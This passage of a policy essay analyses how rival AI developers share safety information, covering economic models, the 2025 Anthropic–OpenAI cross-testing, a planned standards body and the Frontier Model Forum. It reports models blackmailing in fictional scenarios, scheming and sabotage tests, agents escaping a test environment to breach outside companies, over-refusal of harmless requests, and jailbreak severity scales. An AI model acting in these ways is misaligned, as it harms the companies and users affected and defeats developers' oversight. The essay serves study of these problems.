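| 100 | 2 cents | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 4 cents | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

Groups of 100 with a return of 4 cents gave a slightly smaller share than groups of 8 with a return of 25 cents, but the difference was not significant. Each member of the larger groups received about €1 a round from the common pot, compared with about 65 cents in the groups of 8, because more people contributed. Going from 60 to 100 players raised average contributions by 13 to 21 per cent. Doubling the return from 2 to 4 cents raised them by 70 to 82 per cent, so the value of the good to each member mattered much more than the number of members.

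Weimann and colleagues think that people give when it is obvious that everyone gains. They measure this as the return minus 1/*n*, the return at which a group of *n* just breaks even. A group of 100 with a return of 2 cents and a group of 20 with a return of 6 cents are equally far above break-even, and they gave similar amounts (13.4 and 12.0 per cent). If the explanation is right, the organisers of an exchange should work to show members what they have gained from it. Giving also fell between the first and last rounds at every group size, so a burst of reports in a new scheme's first months would be a poor guide to how many it receives in its third year.

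These experiments are good evidence about free riding but weak evidence about candour. Giving a token does not embarrass a player, and the player loses no more by giving it when more people are watching. The players were also not business rivals.

### Models of sharing between competitors

Rivalry is central to two economic models of companies that share information about cyberattacks. In Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, two firms each try to minimise the sum

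probability of a breach × loss from a breach + spending on security.

A firm's own security spending makes a breach less likely, and so does any security work its rival shares with it. In a hypothetical example of the simplest version of the model, each firm would spend 10 on its own, but an outside body makes both share half of what they learn. Each firm then needs to spend only 6.67, because what the other shares is worth the remaining 3.33. Both are as secure as before and spend a third less.

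If firm A stops sharing, firm B has to go back to spending 10. Half of B's work still reaches A, so A spends only 5, which is 1.67 less than when it was sharing. B gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to keep sharing. In the model, B loses nothing by sharing, but even a little effort or risk in preparing the reports would be enough to stop it. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms may choose how much to share, they will share nothing unless somebody changes the incentives.

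One possible remedy is to charge each firm for its rival's actual losses, minus the losses expected if both shared fully. The organiser would need to know what every member stood to lose and how much spending reduced the danger, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate that for AI incidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* notes that there were no mechanisms to reward firms for sharing.

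Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two firms with similar products choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Sharing exposes a firm to leaks, which drive customers away. But it also makes the rival's product more attractive, so the rival can charge more, which eases the pressure on the first firm to cut its own price. Each firm shares some information but never all of it. Firms share more when their products are close substitutes, because a price war would then hurt them most. Each firm also shares more when the other does, and both share more if one commits first.

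The finding that firms share something but never everything follows largely from the model's assumptions. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that a firm's first disclosures bring it more benefit than risk, and that its last ones bring more risk than benefit. They also assume that firms share only true information, though they acknowledge that firms may have reason to lie. Most importantly, the result depends on customers rewarding the sharing. If customers react badly, the firms share nothing. Customers can see that an AI developer belongs to a confidential exchange, but not what it has told the other members. Any commercial reward may therefore come from joining, and a company could receive it without sharing anything.

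Neither model compares groups of different sizes, since both contain only two firms. Gal-Or and Ghose remark in a footnote that the benefit from sharing rises as the number of firms in an industry falls, but they do not model a case with more firms. Naugle, Silva and Aamir simulated sharing among several organisations in *Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs*. Free riding made the exchange less stable and less useful at first, but savings and the value of the information could still make it succeed later, so a poor first year would not prove that a scheme had failed.

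### Repeated dealing and dense ties

Gordon's two firms choose how much to share only once. Members of a real exchange deal with each other repeatedly, so they can respond to each other's behaviour. Suppose two companies send each other a report every month, and for each report the sender loses 1 and the reader gains 2. Each company gains a net 1 a month. A company that keeps quiet for a month gains 2 that month, but if its partner then stops reporting, it misses out on the gain of 1 in every later month. Keeping quiet leaves the company no better off on average as long as there is always at least an even chance that their dealings will last another month.

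The threat to stop cooperating with a free rider is much weaker in a large group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that when one party to a two-way exchange tries to free ride, the other can refuse to cooperate. In a large group, contributors who refused would harm themselves, because they would also lose each other's contributions.

Members also have to notice when a company stops reporting, which is difficult because a quiet company may have had no incidents. If everyone normally sends one report a month and one member stops, the others in a group of six each receive four reports instead of five. In a group of 120, they each receive 118 instead of 119, and are unlikely to notice the difference unless they keep a list of who has reported. Leaks are also harder to trace in a larger group. An author who shared a report with only one partner knows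 immediately who leaked it, but if 119 companies received the report, any of them could be responsible.

Dense ties help because more members find out when one behaves badly. When all six members of a group talk to each other, any two of them have four contacts in common. If one leaks the other's secret or holds back a warning, those four will probably hear of it and can stop confiding in the offender. In the earlier example of 120 companies with five close relationships each, two companies that dealt with each other would have only about 0.14 contacts in common (4 × 4/118) if relationships formed at random. Real companies cluster by region and line of business, so the true figure would be higher, but a company could still behave badly towards one partner without most of the others finding out.

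The organisers of a sharing group can expel a member, a sanction that Olson's theory leaves out because a public good is by definition open to everyone. A large group loses little by expelling a member, since it has many other sources of reports, but in a group of six each remaining member loses a fifth of the reports it receives. The groups that can most easily detect a free rider therefore lose the most by expelling one. AI developers have a further reason to hesitate, because a developer that no longer receives warnings is more likely to have an accident that damages the whole industry.

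### A worked example of leaks

*Cybersecurity Information Sharing Incentives and Barriers* (Koepke, 2017) lists the size of the receiving group among the things that discourage firms from sharing. It also began with the hypothesis that firms share more readily with larger organisations. Both could be true, because a larger audience increases the risk to the firm that shares a report and the value of the report.

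The following numbers are invented to show how the two effects compare. A report costs its author 1 to prepare. Each other member has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the rest, and a leak costs the author 100. The report is worth 2 to each member that receives it. In a group of *n*, the chance that none of the *n* − 1 recipients leaks is 0.99^(*n*−1), so

author's expected cost = 1 + 100 × (1 − 0.99^(*n*−1)).

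Alternatively, the author can report through a custodian. If only the custodian knows who wrote the report, and is as likely to leak as any one member, the author's expected loss is 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2, regardless of group size.

| Members | Chance of a leak | Author's expected cost | Value to the other members | Author's cost with a custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4.9% | 5.9 | 10 | 2 |
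| 120 | 69.8% | 70.8 | 238 | 2 |

If every member reports once without a custodian, each also receives reports worth 2 from every other member. After subtracting its own losses from reporting, a member breaks even in the group of two, gains 4.1 in the group of six and gains 167.2 in the group of 120. Members therefore benefit most from the largest group, even with its leaks. But the incentive to stay silent while others report is also strongest there, because silence avoids a loss of 70.8, compared with 5.9 in the group of six.

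The result depends on how discreet the members are. Six companies that know each other well might each have a leak risk of only 0.1 per cent, which would lower the author's cost to 1.5, less than with the custodian. To lower it to 2 in the group of 120, every member's risk would have to be below 0.01 per cent. An organiser could not count on that from 119 companies, many of which the author does not know.

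A custodian's risk may rise above 1 per cent as the network grows, because one that holds the secrets of 120 companies is a more attractive target for hackers than one that holds the secrets of six. A single break-in could expose every author. Custodians may also pass on information deliberately. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how the security firm NGSS cut its ties in 2003 with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting software flaws, after claiming that CERT had given NGSS's findings to outsiders. Custodians can be slow, too. Naugle and colleagues note that cybersecurity sharing centres have been slower to pass on data than organisations that deal with each other directly.

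### Trust and anonymity

The custodian in the example protects authors only if readers cannot guess who they are. In a group of two, removing the name achieves nothing. In a group of six, each reader has five possible authors to choose from, so a random guess has a 20 per cent chance of being right. In a group of 120, the chance is 0.8 per cent. An accusation based on such a guess could do real damage in the group of six but would have very little credibility in the group of 120, even though an average of one reader would be right in either group if every reader guessed once.

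Small groups must therefore rely on trust, while large ones can use anonymity. A medium-sized group may find both difficult. With 20 members, the burden of telling everyone directly is 18.4 in the invented example, and an unsigned report has only 19 possible authors even before anyone looks at the details.

Those details matter a great deal for AI, because anonymity depends on how many members could plausibly have had the incident. If only six of the 120 members train frontier models, a reader at one of them who sees a report about a fault in frontier training can narrow the source to the other five, just as in the group of six. An unsigned account of the faulty test environment at Irregular, the contractor in several of the 2026 incidents, would have pointed to Irregular's customers. A custodian can leave such details out, but another developer may need them to check its own systems.

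Anonymity also weakens the pressure to contribute. Members cannot thank or return a favour to an author they cannot identify, and they cannot see who has stopped reporting. A custodian who knows the names could privately count each member's reports and remind or expel members who don't report, without revealing what anyone had reported. The other members would have to trust that the count was fair.

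## Two developers testing each other's models, and the plan for a joint standards body

Two companies that examine each other cannot be anonymous, and they have no third member to settle a disagreement. They have to rely on the fact that each holds findings that could embarrass the other. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in June and early July 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2025) covers Anthropic's.

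### How the 2025 exercise worked

Both companies tested models that were already on sale, using the API, the interface through which software developers send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the filters outside its models that would have blocked the test requests. The results therefore apply to the models themselves and not to products such as ChatGPT, which add their own filters and instructions.

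| | Anthropic testing OpenAI | OpenAI testing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Behaviour tested | Helping with misuse, flattering users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage | Putting the operator's instructions before the user's, resisting jailbreaks, factual accuracy, scheming |
| Scale of one main test | About 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns | 13 scenarios, each run 100 times |
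| Could the tester read the model's private reasoning? | No | Yes |

Anthropic automated much of its testing. Working from 250 short instructions, one copy of Claude invented situations and played the user in long conversations with the model under test. Another copy scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. In one OpenAI test, a model had to keep a password secret while a user tried to trick it into revealing it. In scheming tests it designed with the evaluator Apollo Research, OpenAI gave agents problems such as an impossible programming task, to see whether they would admit failure or falsely claim to have finished.

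Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company to be "egregiously misaligned". But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful projects, such as making drugs or planning a terrorist attack, and a simple direct request was usually enough. The reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. It also refused harmless requests most often, in about 4 per cent of transcripts, compared with under 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. In a fictional scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent.

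OpenAI found that both Claude models and o3 never revealed the password in its tests. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of factual questions when they couldn't look anything up. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. The two companies' models schemed at nearly the same rates.

Each company had built its tests around its own models, which makes comparisons unreliable. Anthropic wrote its instructions for using software tools in a format that suited Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6 per cent of transcripts. OpenAI's testers had chosen some of their trick questions because they worked on OpenAI's models, so, unsurprisingly, Claude resisted them better. Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons.

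### How candid the two reports were

The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings. An exchange like this lets the company under review correct mistakes, but also ask for gentler wording. Readers would need to see the earlier drafts to know whether either happened.

The published reports are nevertheless fairly candid. Anthropic printed examples of OpenAI's models giving dangerous help, and OpenAI printed examples of Claude revealing a password and misleading people. Both also reported results unflattering to themselves. Anthropic found that its own models were significantly better than OpenAI's at sabotaging a task unnoticed, although it attributed most of the gap to its testing set-up. When OpenAI's automatic grader scored Claude below o3 at resisting jailbreaks, staff checked many of the answers by hand and concluded that most of the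 gap came from grading errors.

Neither company risked much. The worst results concerned models that OpenAI was already replacing. It launched GPT-5 in early August, after the tests ended but before the reports came out, and could say that the new model had improved on several of the weaknesses. A reviewer would find it much harder to be candid about a serious fault in a model about to go on sale.

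### What the exercise did not check

The exercise covered only the behaviour of released models. Any customer could have run similar tests through the same API, although the rival supplied its own in-house tests and got relaxed filters in return. Neither company examined the other's unreleased models, internal incident records or how its staff respond when something goes wrong. Peer reviewers in nuclear power, by comparison, visit the plant and watch people work.

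Most of the agent incidents of 2026 came from things the exercise did not cover. Before the Hugging Face breach, a rival testing OpenAI's models through the API might have noticed that they tended to cheat, but it could not have found the hole in the test environment or questioned the decision to let a suspicious run continue.

The companies also disagreed about how much effort the exercise took. OpenAI called the tests straightforward to run, though it wanted more standard tools. Anthropic said such close coordination "demands substantial logistical investment" and expected it to remain a small part of its safety testing. It thought publishing its tests for anyone to use would often be a more practical way to reach other developers.

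### Attempts at a second round

Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked the special access soon after the tests, in a dispute over terms of use. A reviewer that depends on a competitor for access can lose it in such a dispute, whoever is right. According to iAfrica, both teams still wanted to continue. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, hoped that joint testing would become a "regular practice", and the companies hoped that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would take it up too.

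The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a further agreement. According to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, the talks got as far as contracts before the deal fell through. Ehsan sees this as a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. That goes too far, since the same two companies had already completed one voluntary exchange. But they had not committed to another round, which weakened the incentive that repeated dealing provides. No completed cross-test between frontier developers has come to light since 2025.

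Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wants to extend the idea to a larger group. On 14 September 2026 he proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies run safety tests on one another's models before release. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he admitted the competitors had not agreed.

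The number of reviews in such a scheme would rise quickly with membership. If each of *n* developers tests every other,

number of reviews = *n*(*n* − 1).

Two developers need two reviews to test each other's models, while Musk's group of eight or nine would need 56 or 72 each time every member had a new model. Musk has in mind a "test harness", software that runs a set of tests automatically, which would reduce the work in each review. The trouble that OpenAI's models had with Anthropic's format suggests that somebody would still have to adapt the software to each company's models. The number of reviews could be cut to eight or nine if each developer tested only one other, or if all of them sent their models to a central body.

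### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a central body of this kind in July 2026. The month before, the US government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two new models worldwide for about two weeks. Hassabis wanted a published testing procedure that would make such decisions more predictable. According to TechCentral, developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover deception and abilities useful for cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the procedure worked, models would have to pass it before being sold in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

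Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms. The industry pays for it and the government oversees it. The AI body would also have government backing and industry money, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with its direction but preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

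On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the body's provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By then the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight, which is an important part of the FINRA model. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that they had wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order had not won enough support inside the Trump administration.

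The most detailed account of what the Authority would do comes from 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which draws on The Information's report. The Authority would

- support testing by third parties before a model's release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made; and
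- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. A US government centre already does some of this testing, and some members doubted it had the resources to keep up.

Musk proposed that developers examine one another's systems. His proposal is easy to confuse with the standards body because it became public the day before OpenAI confirmed its work on that body, but nothing in these accounts of the standards body involves such examinations.

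The companies have not published any incident-reporting rules, and the content of those rules matters more than their existence. The companies would have to decide whether near misses count, how soon a report is due and who can read it. The Authority's other duties could discourage candour, because checking whether developers keep their promises means holding them to account. Few of the schemes that Wei and Heim studied combine accountability with learning from failures. The Authority could also offer its founders little anonymity. If they were the only members, each would know that an unsigned report from another company came from one of two companies.

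### Where the plan stood in December 2026

The three companies appear to have announced no launch of the Authority by early December 2026, although some headlines make it sound as if it already exists. In late September they hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. The working group was still discussing candidates for chief executive, some of whom nobody had yet approached, and had not settled how membership would work. No one had said what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

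Meanwhile the White House had set its own deadlines. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. If they meet these deadlines and the Authority starts in 2027, they will have chosen their auditors before the Authority can certify any.

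### Should rivals review each other?

Rivals are attractive reviewers mainly because of their expertise. Bowman and colleagues point out that companies do much of the research on testing for misalignment internally and publish it late or not at all. This leaves each company with blind spots that another might notice. Musk argues that competitors would be far more likely to find problems than a company reviewing its own work.

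The value of a rival's review depends on how much its methods differ from the developer's own. Suppose a developer's tests miss 20 per cent of serious faults and a rival's tests miss 40 per cent. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, only 8 per cent of faults escape both (0.2 × 0.4). But if the rival uses similar methods and overlooks everything the developer overlooked, the review finds no new faults and 20 per cent still escape. The 2025 exercise seems to have fallen somewhere between these cases. OpenAI said that many of Anthropic's tests were close to its own research and that the results generally agreed with what it already knew. Other tests, such as those for whistleblowing, covered behaviour that OpenAI did not usually test.

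Rivals might go easy on each other, because each has an interest in the public believing that AI is safe and a company that publishes a harsh report can expect one in return. Repeated dealings encourage two companies to share information, but can equally sustain a tacit agreement to keep quiet. With more than two members, an organiser could arrange the reviews in a ring so that no company reviews its own reviewer, although the members could still all agree to be lenient.

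Musk is counting on rivals to be harsh, because a company gains when a competitor's product looks dangerous. Exaggeration is probably a smaller problem than leniency. A company that thinks a finding is unfair can publish the transcripts or ask somebody else to repeat the test, but outsiders can't challenge a finding that the reviewer left out. An independent evaluator could check for leniency by testing a sample of the same models and comparing its findings with the rival's.

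Trade secrets limit what a rival can examine. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that developers fear even outside evaluators working on their premises could take valuable information to competitors. Precautions under discussion include having company staff watch the evaluators at work and forbidding them to work for two developers at once. The second precaution would rule out a rival's employees. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the problem in 2025 by testing only models that they were already selling to the public, but a deeper review would require them to reveal more.

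This is a good reason to prefer independent reviewers. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI want independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release. But independence is a matter of degree. The consulting firm Accenture is Anthropic's first "embedded evaluator", with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. A rival developer at least does not depend on income from the company it reviews.

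An outside evaluator may also have less say over publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removed confidential details but did not ask to approve the full text. In a mutual exercise, each company has its own findings to publish and can withhold them if the other makes unreasonable demands.

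Smaller companies object that the largest developers would write rules for everyone else. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) records that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission was also "deeply suspicious" when Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could coordinate on safety.

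Hassabis's proposal partly addresses these objections by exempting start-ups and giving open-source developers seats on the board. An exemption would save a small company the cost of testing. But according to 李, the Authority would set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation, so a company without a vote could lose its exemption whenever the members changed them. Leaving out small organisations such as Trajectory Labs, whose test agents probed Epoch AI's website in October 2026, would also mean missing some of their incidents.

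## Six companies: the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

The Standards Authority is still a plan, but its three founders already exchange confidential safety information through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Forum as a nonprofit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. One of its original tasks was to create secure ways for companies and governments to share what they know about AI risks. All six companies signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. By then, the Forum had spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what the agreement would cover and what legal protection it needed.

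The Forum is a small organisation controlled by its member companies, whose fees fund it and whose employees make up its board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one director from each company, most of whom work on policy or public affairs. It also lists revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before.

New members must be able to build or deploy frontier models and must have a record of taking safety seriously, which, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, includes having a review process that can delay or stop a model's launch. They must also take part in the Forum's activities and support its safety work financially for at least three years. This commitment means that members deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

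### What members may share and how they may use it

The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, which are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning;
- threats, meaning people who try to break into models or manipulate them, and the methods they use; and
- "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons.

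A company that receives such information may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, training models more safely, planning responses to incidents, testing models, strengthening safeguards, safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for abnormal behaviour, and finding weaknesses in the company's own systems. Training is the most sensitive of these because better training also makes a model easier to sell. Members may generate training data from shared material, but only to close known safety gaps.

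The full text of the agreement is not public, and the Forum has not explained how anyone would catch a member that broke these limits. Knowing how to jailbreak a rival's model could help a sales team, or give engineers hints about how the model works. Employees can't easily forget what they learned for one purpose when working on another. A company that shares such information has to trust the other five to keep it within the right teams, which is easier when its own staff know the people on those teams. The Forum's working groups help staff get to know each other. Its biosafety group, for instance, has brought together experts from inside and outside the member companies every two months.

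### From one company's discovery to another's repair

Suppose one member finds a way of wording requests that gets a model to help attack a computer network. The table shows how information about this jailbreak reaches a rival, which then repairs its own model.

| Step | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| A member finds the jailbreak | Jailbreaks fall within the agreement | Whether members report flaws in each other's models or only in their own |
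| It decides whether to share | Sharing is voluntary | Who in the company decides, and how long this takes |
| It prepares the material | Legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law | What the member must remove, and who checks |
| It sends the material | The exchange is confidential, and began among the six members | Whether all five others receive it, whether Forum staff read it, and whether it carries the sender's name |
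| A rival tries the jailbreak on its own model | Testing models and improving safeguards are permitted uses | Which of the rival's employees may see it |
| The rival repairs its model | Sharing has led to improvements at member firms | Which improvements, how soon, and whether the sender hears about them |

The fourth row matters most for candour. If Forum staff receive every item and remove the sender's name, the Forum acts as a custodian. If members write to each other directly, it is closer to a host. Its early practice suggests direct contact. Before the agreement, it held trial briefings for researchers at other members on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about misuse of its models. This was a cautious start, since both companies had already chosen to publish. In any case, removing the sender's name would do little to disguise a flaw in a model that only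 one member makes.

A dispute in June 2026 involved the kind of information the agreement covers. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found prompts that got past some safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's newly released model, and produced restricted information about cyberattacks. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* collects several news organisations' accounts of what followed. Amazon raised the matter with senior US officials, although one source said the government had asked for Amazon's opinion. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company was given 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had no earlier warning of a national security threat. The government then imposed the export controls described in the previous section.

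It is unclear from these accounts whether Amazon also told Anthropic, through the Forum or otherwise. Nothing in them suggests that Amazon betrayed a confidence, because its researchers found the flaw themselves in a model already on sale. A voluntary agreement also does not stop a member from answering a government's questions. But the episode gave every member a reason to worry about what a rival might do with a jailbreak. A company considering whether to tell the others about a weakness in its own new model may well have decided to repair it first.

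### Does a model's own misbehaviour count?

The three categories fit attacks on models better than they fit models that act without permission. In the breach of Hugging Face, for example, the agents' skill at hacking was clearly a capability of concern, and so perhaps was their ability to coordinate, since the Forum includes "model autonomy" in that category. But the agents escaped through a hole in OpenAI's test environment, not in a model, and the breach itself was an event rather than a capability. A member could share that its model can break out of a test without mentioning that it has done so.

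Anthropic's visa applications are harder to classify, because nobody attacked the model and filling in a form is not an ability that threatens large-scale harm. They fit the first category best, since a model that submits a real form when told to practise has a weakness that affects its intended functioning. But all the Forum's examples in that category involve somebody attacking a model or trying to get round its safeguards, so a lawyer could probably justify either sharing the case or withholding it.

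Accounts of runaway agents fit the list of permitted uses better, because they would help members detect abnormal behaviour and plan their response to incidents. The Forum could settle the question by adding a fourth category for unauthorised actions in testing, training or use. It would also have to say whether a fault in a contractor's test environment qualifies. Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models hacked outside companies in Irregular's tests, all belong to the Forum, so they had a channel for warning each other. Whether any of them used it is not public.

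Members still have to make any legally required reports separately. The Frontier Model Forum said in slides for a government workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

### What the Forum achieved in its first year

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, reports that members exchanged details of security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used the agreement to develop test data for "dual-use" prompts and guidance on how models should respond to them. A dual-use prompt, such as a question about how to exploit a software flaw, could come from an honest user or an attacker. A dataset of this kind may be more useful than the individual warnings behind it, because each member can run it on every new model, whereas a single jailbreak is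 much less useful once everyone has blocked it.

The Forum has not published the number of items shared, how many each member contributed or how long members waited before sharing. It could release all three figures without revealing confidential information. The current public description would be the same if one company contributed every item and the other five only received them. It would also help if the Forum published an example of a flaw that one member found and another fixed.

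The Forum has an interest in presenting the scheme as a success. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, its executive director, Chris Meserole, urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's own, before creating new ones. He argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). That may be right, but Congress had no figures for judging how well the Forum's channel worked. The Forum had said in May that it would publish more lessons from its information sharing over the coming months, but its *Publications* page listed no further update on the subject up to September.

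The members' most visible joint product since then is a method for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that without a common scale, two organisations may rate the same jailbreak differently and spend time on the wrong jailbreaks. The central disagreement in the Fable 5 dispute had been over severity. Amodei reportedly argued that the jailbreak Amazon had found was narrow, while the government thought it serious enough for export controls. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* noted that nobody had confirmed how severe the jailbreak was, or even that it existed.

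After Fable 5 went back on sale, Anthropic published its own draft scale, which it had been developing with partners in a separate cybersecurity programme. The Forum's version, released in November, uses almost the same four measures.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the jailbreak add to what an attacker can already do? | Capability gain | Capability gain |
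| How many kinds of task does it work on? | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How easily can someone turn it into a real attack? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

Anthropic's draft adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. On its last measure, a jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Leaking a jailbreak therefore makes it more severe on this scale, even though neither the technique nor the model has changed. Companies that share jailbreaks with a wider group have to weigh the risk of a leak against the benefit of more members repairing their models.

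A common scale should make it easier to share jailbreaks, because recipients can see which ones need attention first. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors reach similar ratings. It is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026.

### Sharing information about copied models

The best-documented exchange between members concerns outsiders who copy their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers legitimately distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) deals with people who do it covertly to someone else's model, often in breach of the terms of use. They may ask the stronger model to explain its reasoning on difficult problems, or to grade another model's work and justify the grades, and then train their own model on the replies. The Forum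 presents this as a safety problem because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

Large sums are also at stake. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models. According to one anonymous source, US officials had estimated that unauthorised copying cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

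Each type of request used for copying also has innocent uses, so a developer may struggle to recognise a copier from its own records. Knowing that the same people had sent similar requests to a rival would help. Such a warning causes little embarrassment because the wrongdoer is an outsider. The sender can also benefit when its rival acts on the warning. For example, OpenAI could lose customers if a Chinese company copied Google's model and sold the result cheaply.

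A company that reports its own agents' misbehaviour has none of these advantages. The exchange about copying shows that rivals can share sensitive information when their commercial interests coincide, but it is weak evidence that they would report their own failures. It may also involve only half of the Forum's members. If only the three companies named in the report took part, the exchange would connect three of the 15 possible pairs of members, a network density of 0.2.

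Copying also makes it hard to apply the rule that members may use shared information only for safety and security. Blocking a copier's account protects the public from an unsafeguarded model, but it also protects the developer's income, and nobody can separate the two motives. A cheaper competitor could see the same exchange of information as dominant companies acting together to keep it out. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said guidance on copying would be especially valuable. More than a year after the companies signed the agreement, their lawyers apparently still had doubts about what the companies could tell each other.

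### How outsiders score the companies

Independent assessments depend on what companies choose to make public. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. This is a sensible way to check promises about openness, but it works badly for confidential sharing. A company that privately told its rivals everything would score no better than one that shared nothing, unless it also disclosed something publicly.

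The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, also has difficulty measuring how much signatories share. It gives Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta identical entries on sharing with industry, describing the agreement and calling the details of its implementation and use "unclear". For xAI, it found no public evidence of systematic sharing of incident data with other companies. The entries therefore only distinguish companies that signed from those that did not.

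The institute based its entries on the March 2025 announcement, before the Forum published its first-year update. The update adds some detail about what members exchanged but gives no results for individual companies, so the institute would still have no basis for scoring them differently.

### Would a larger group work?

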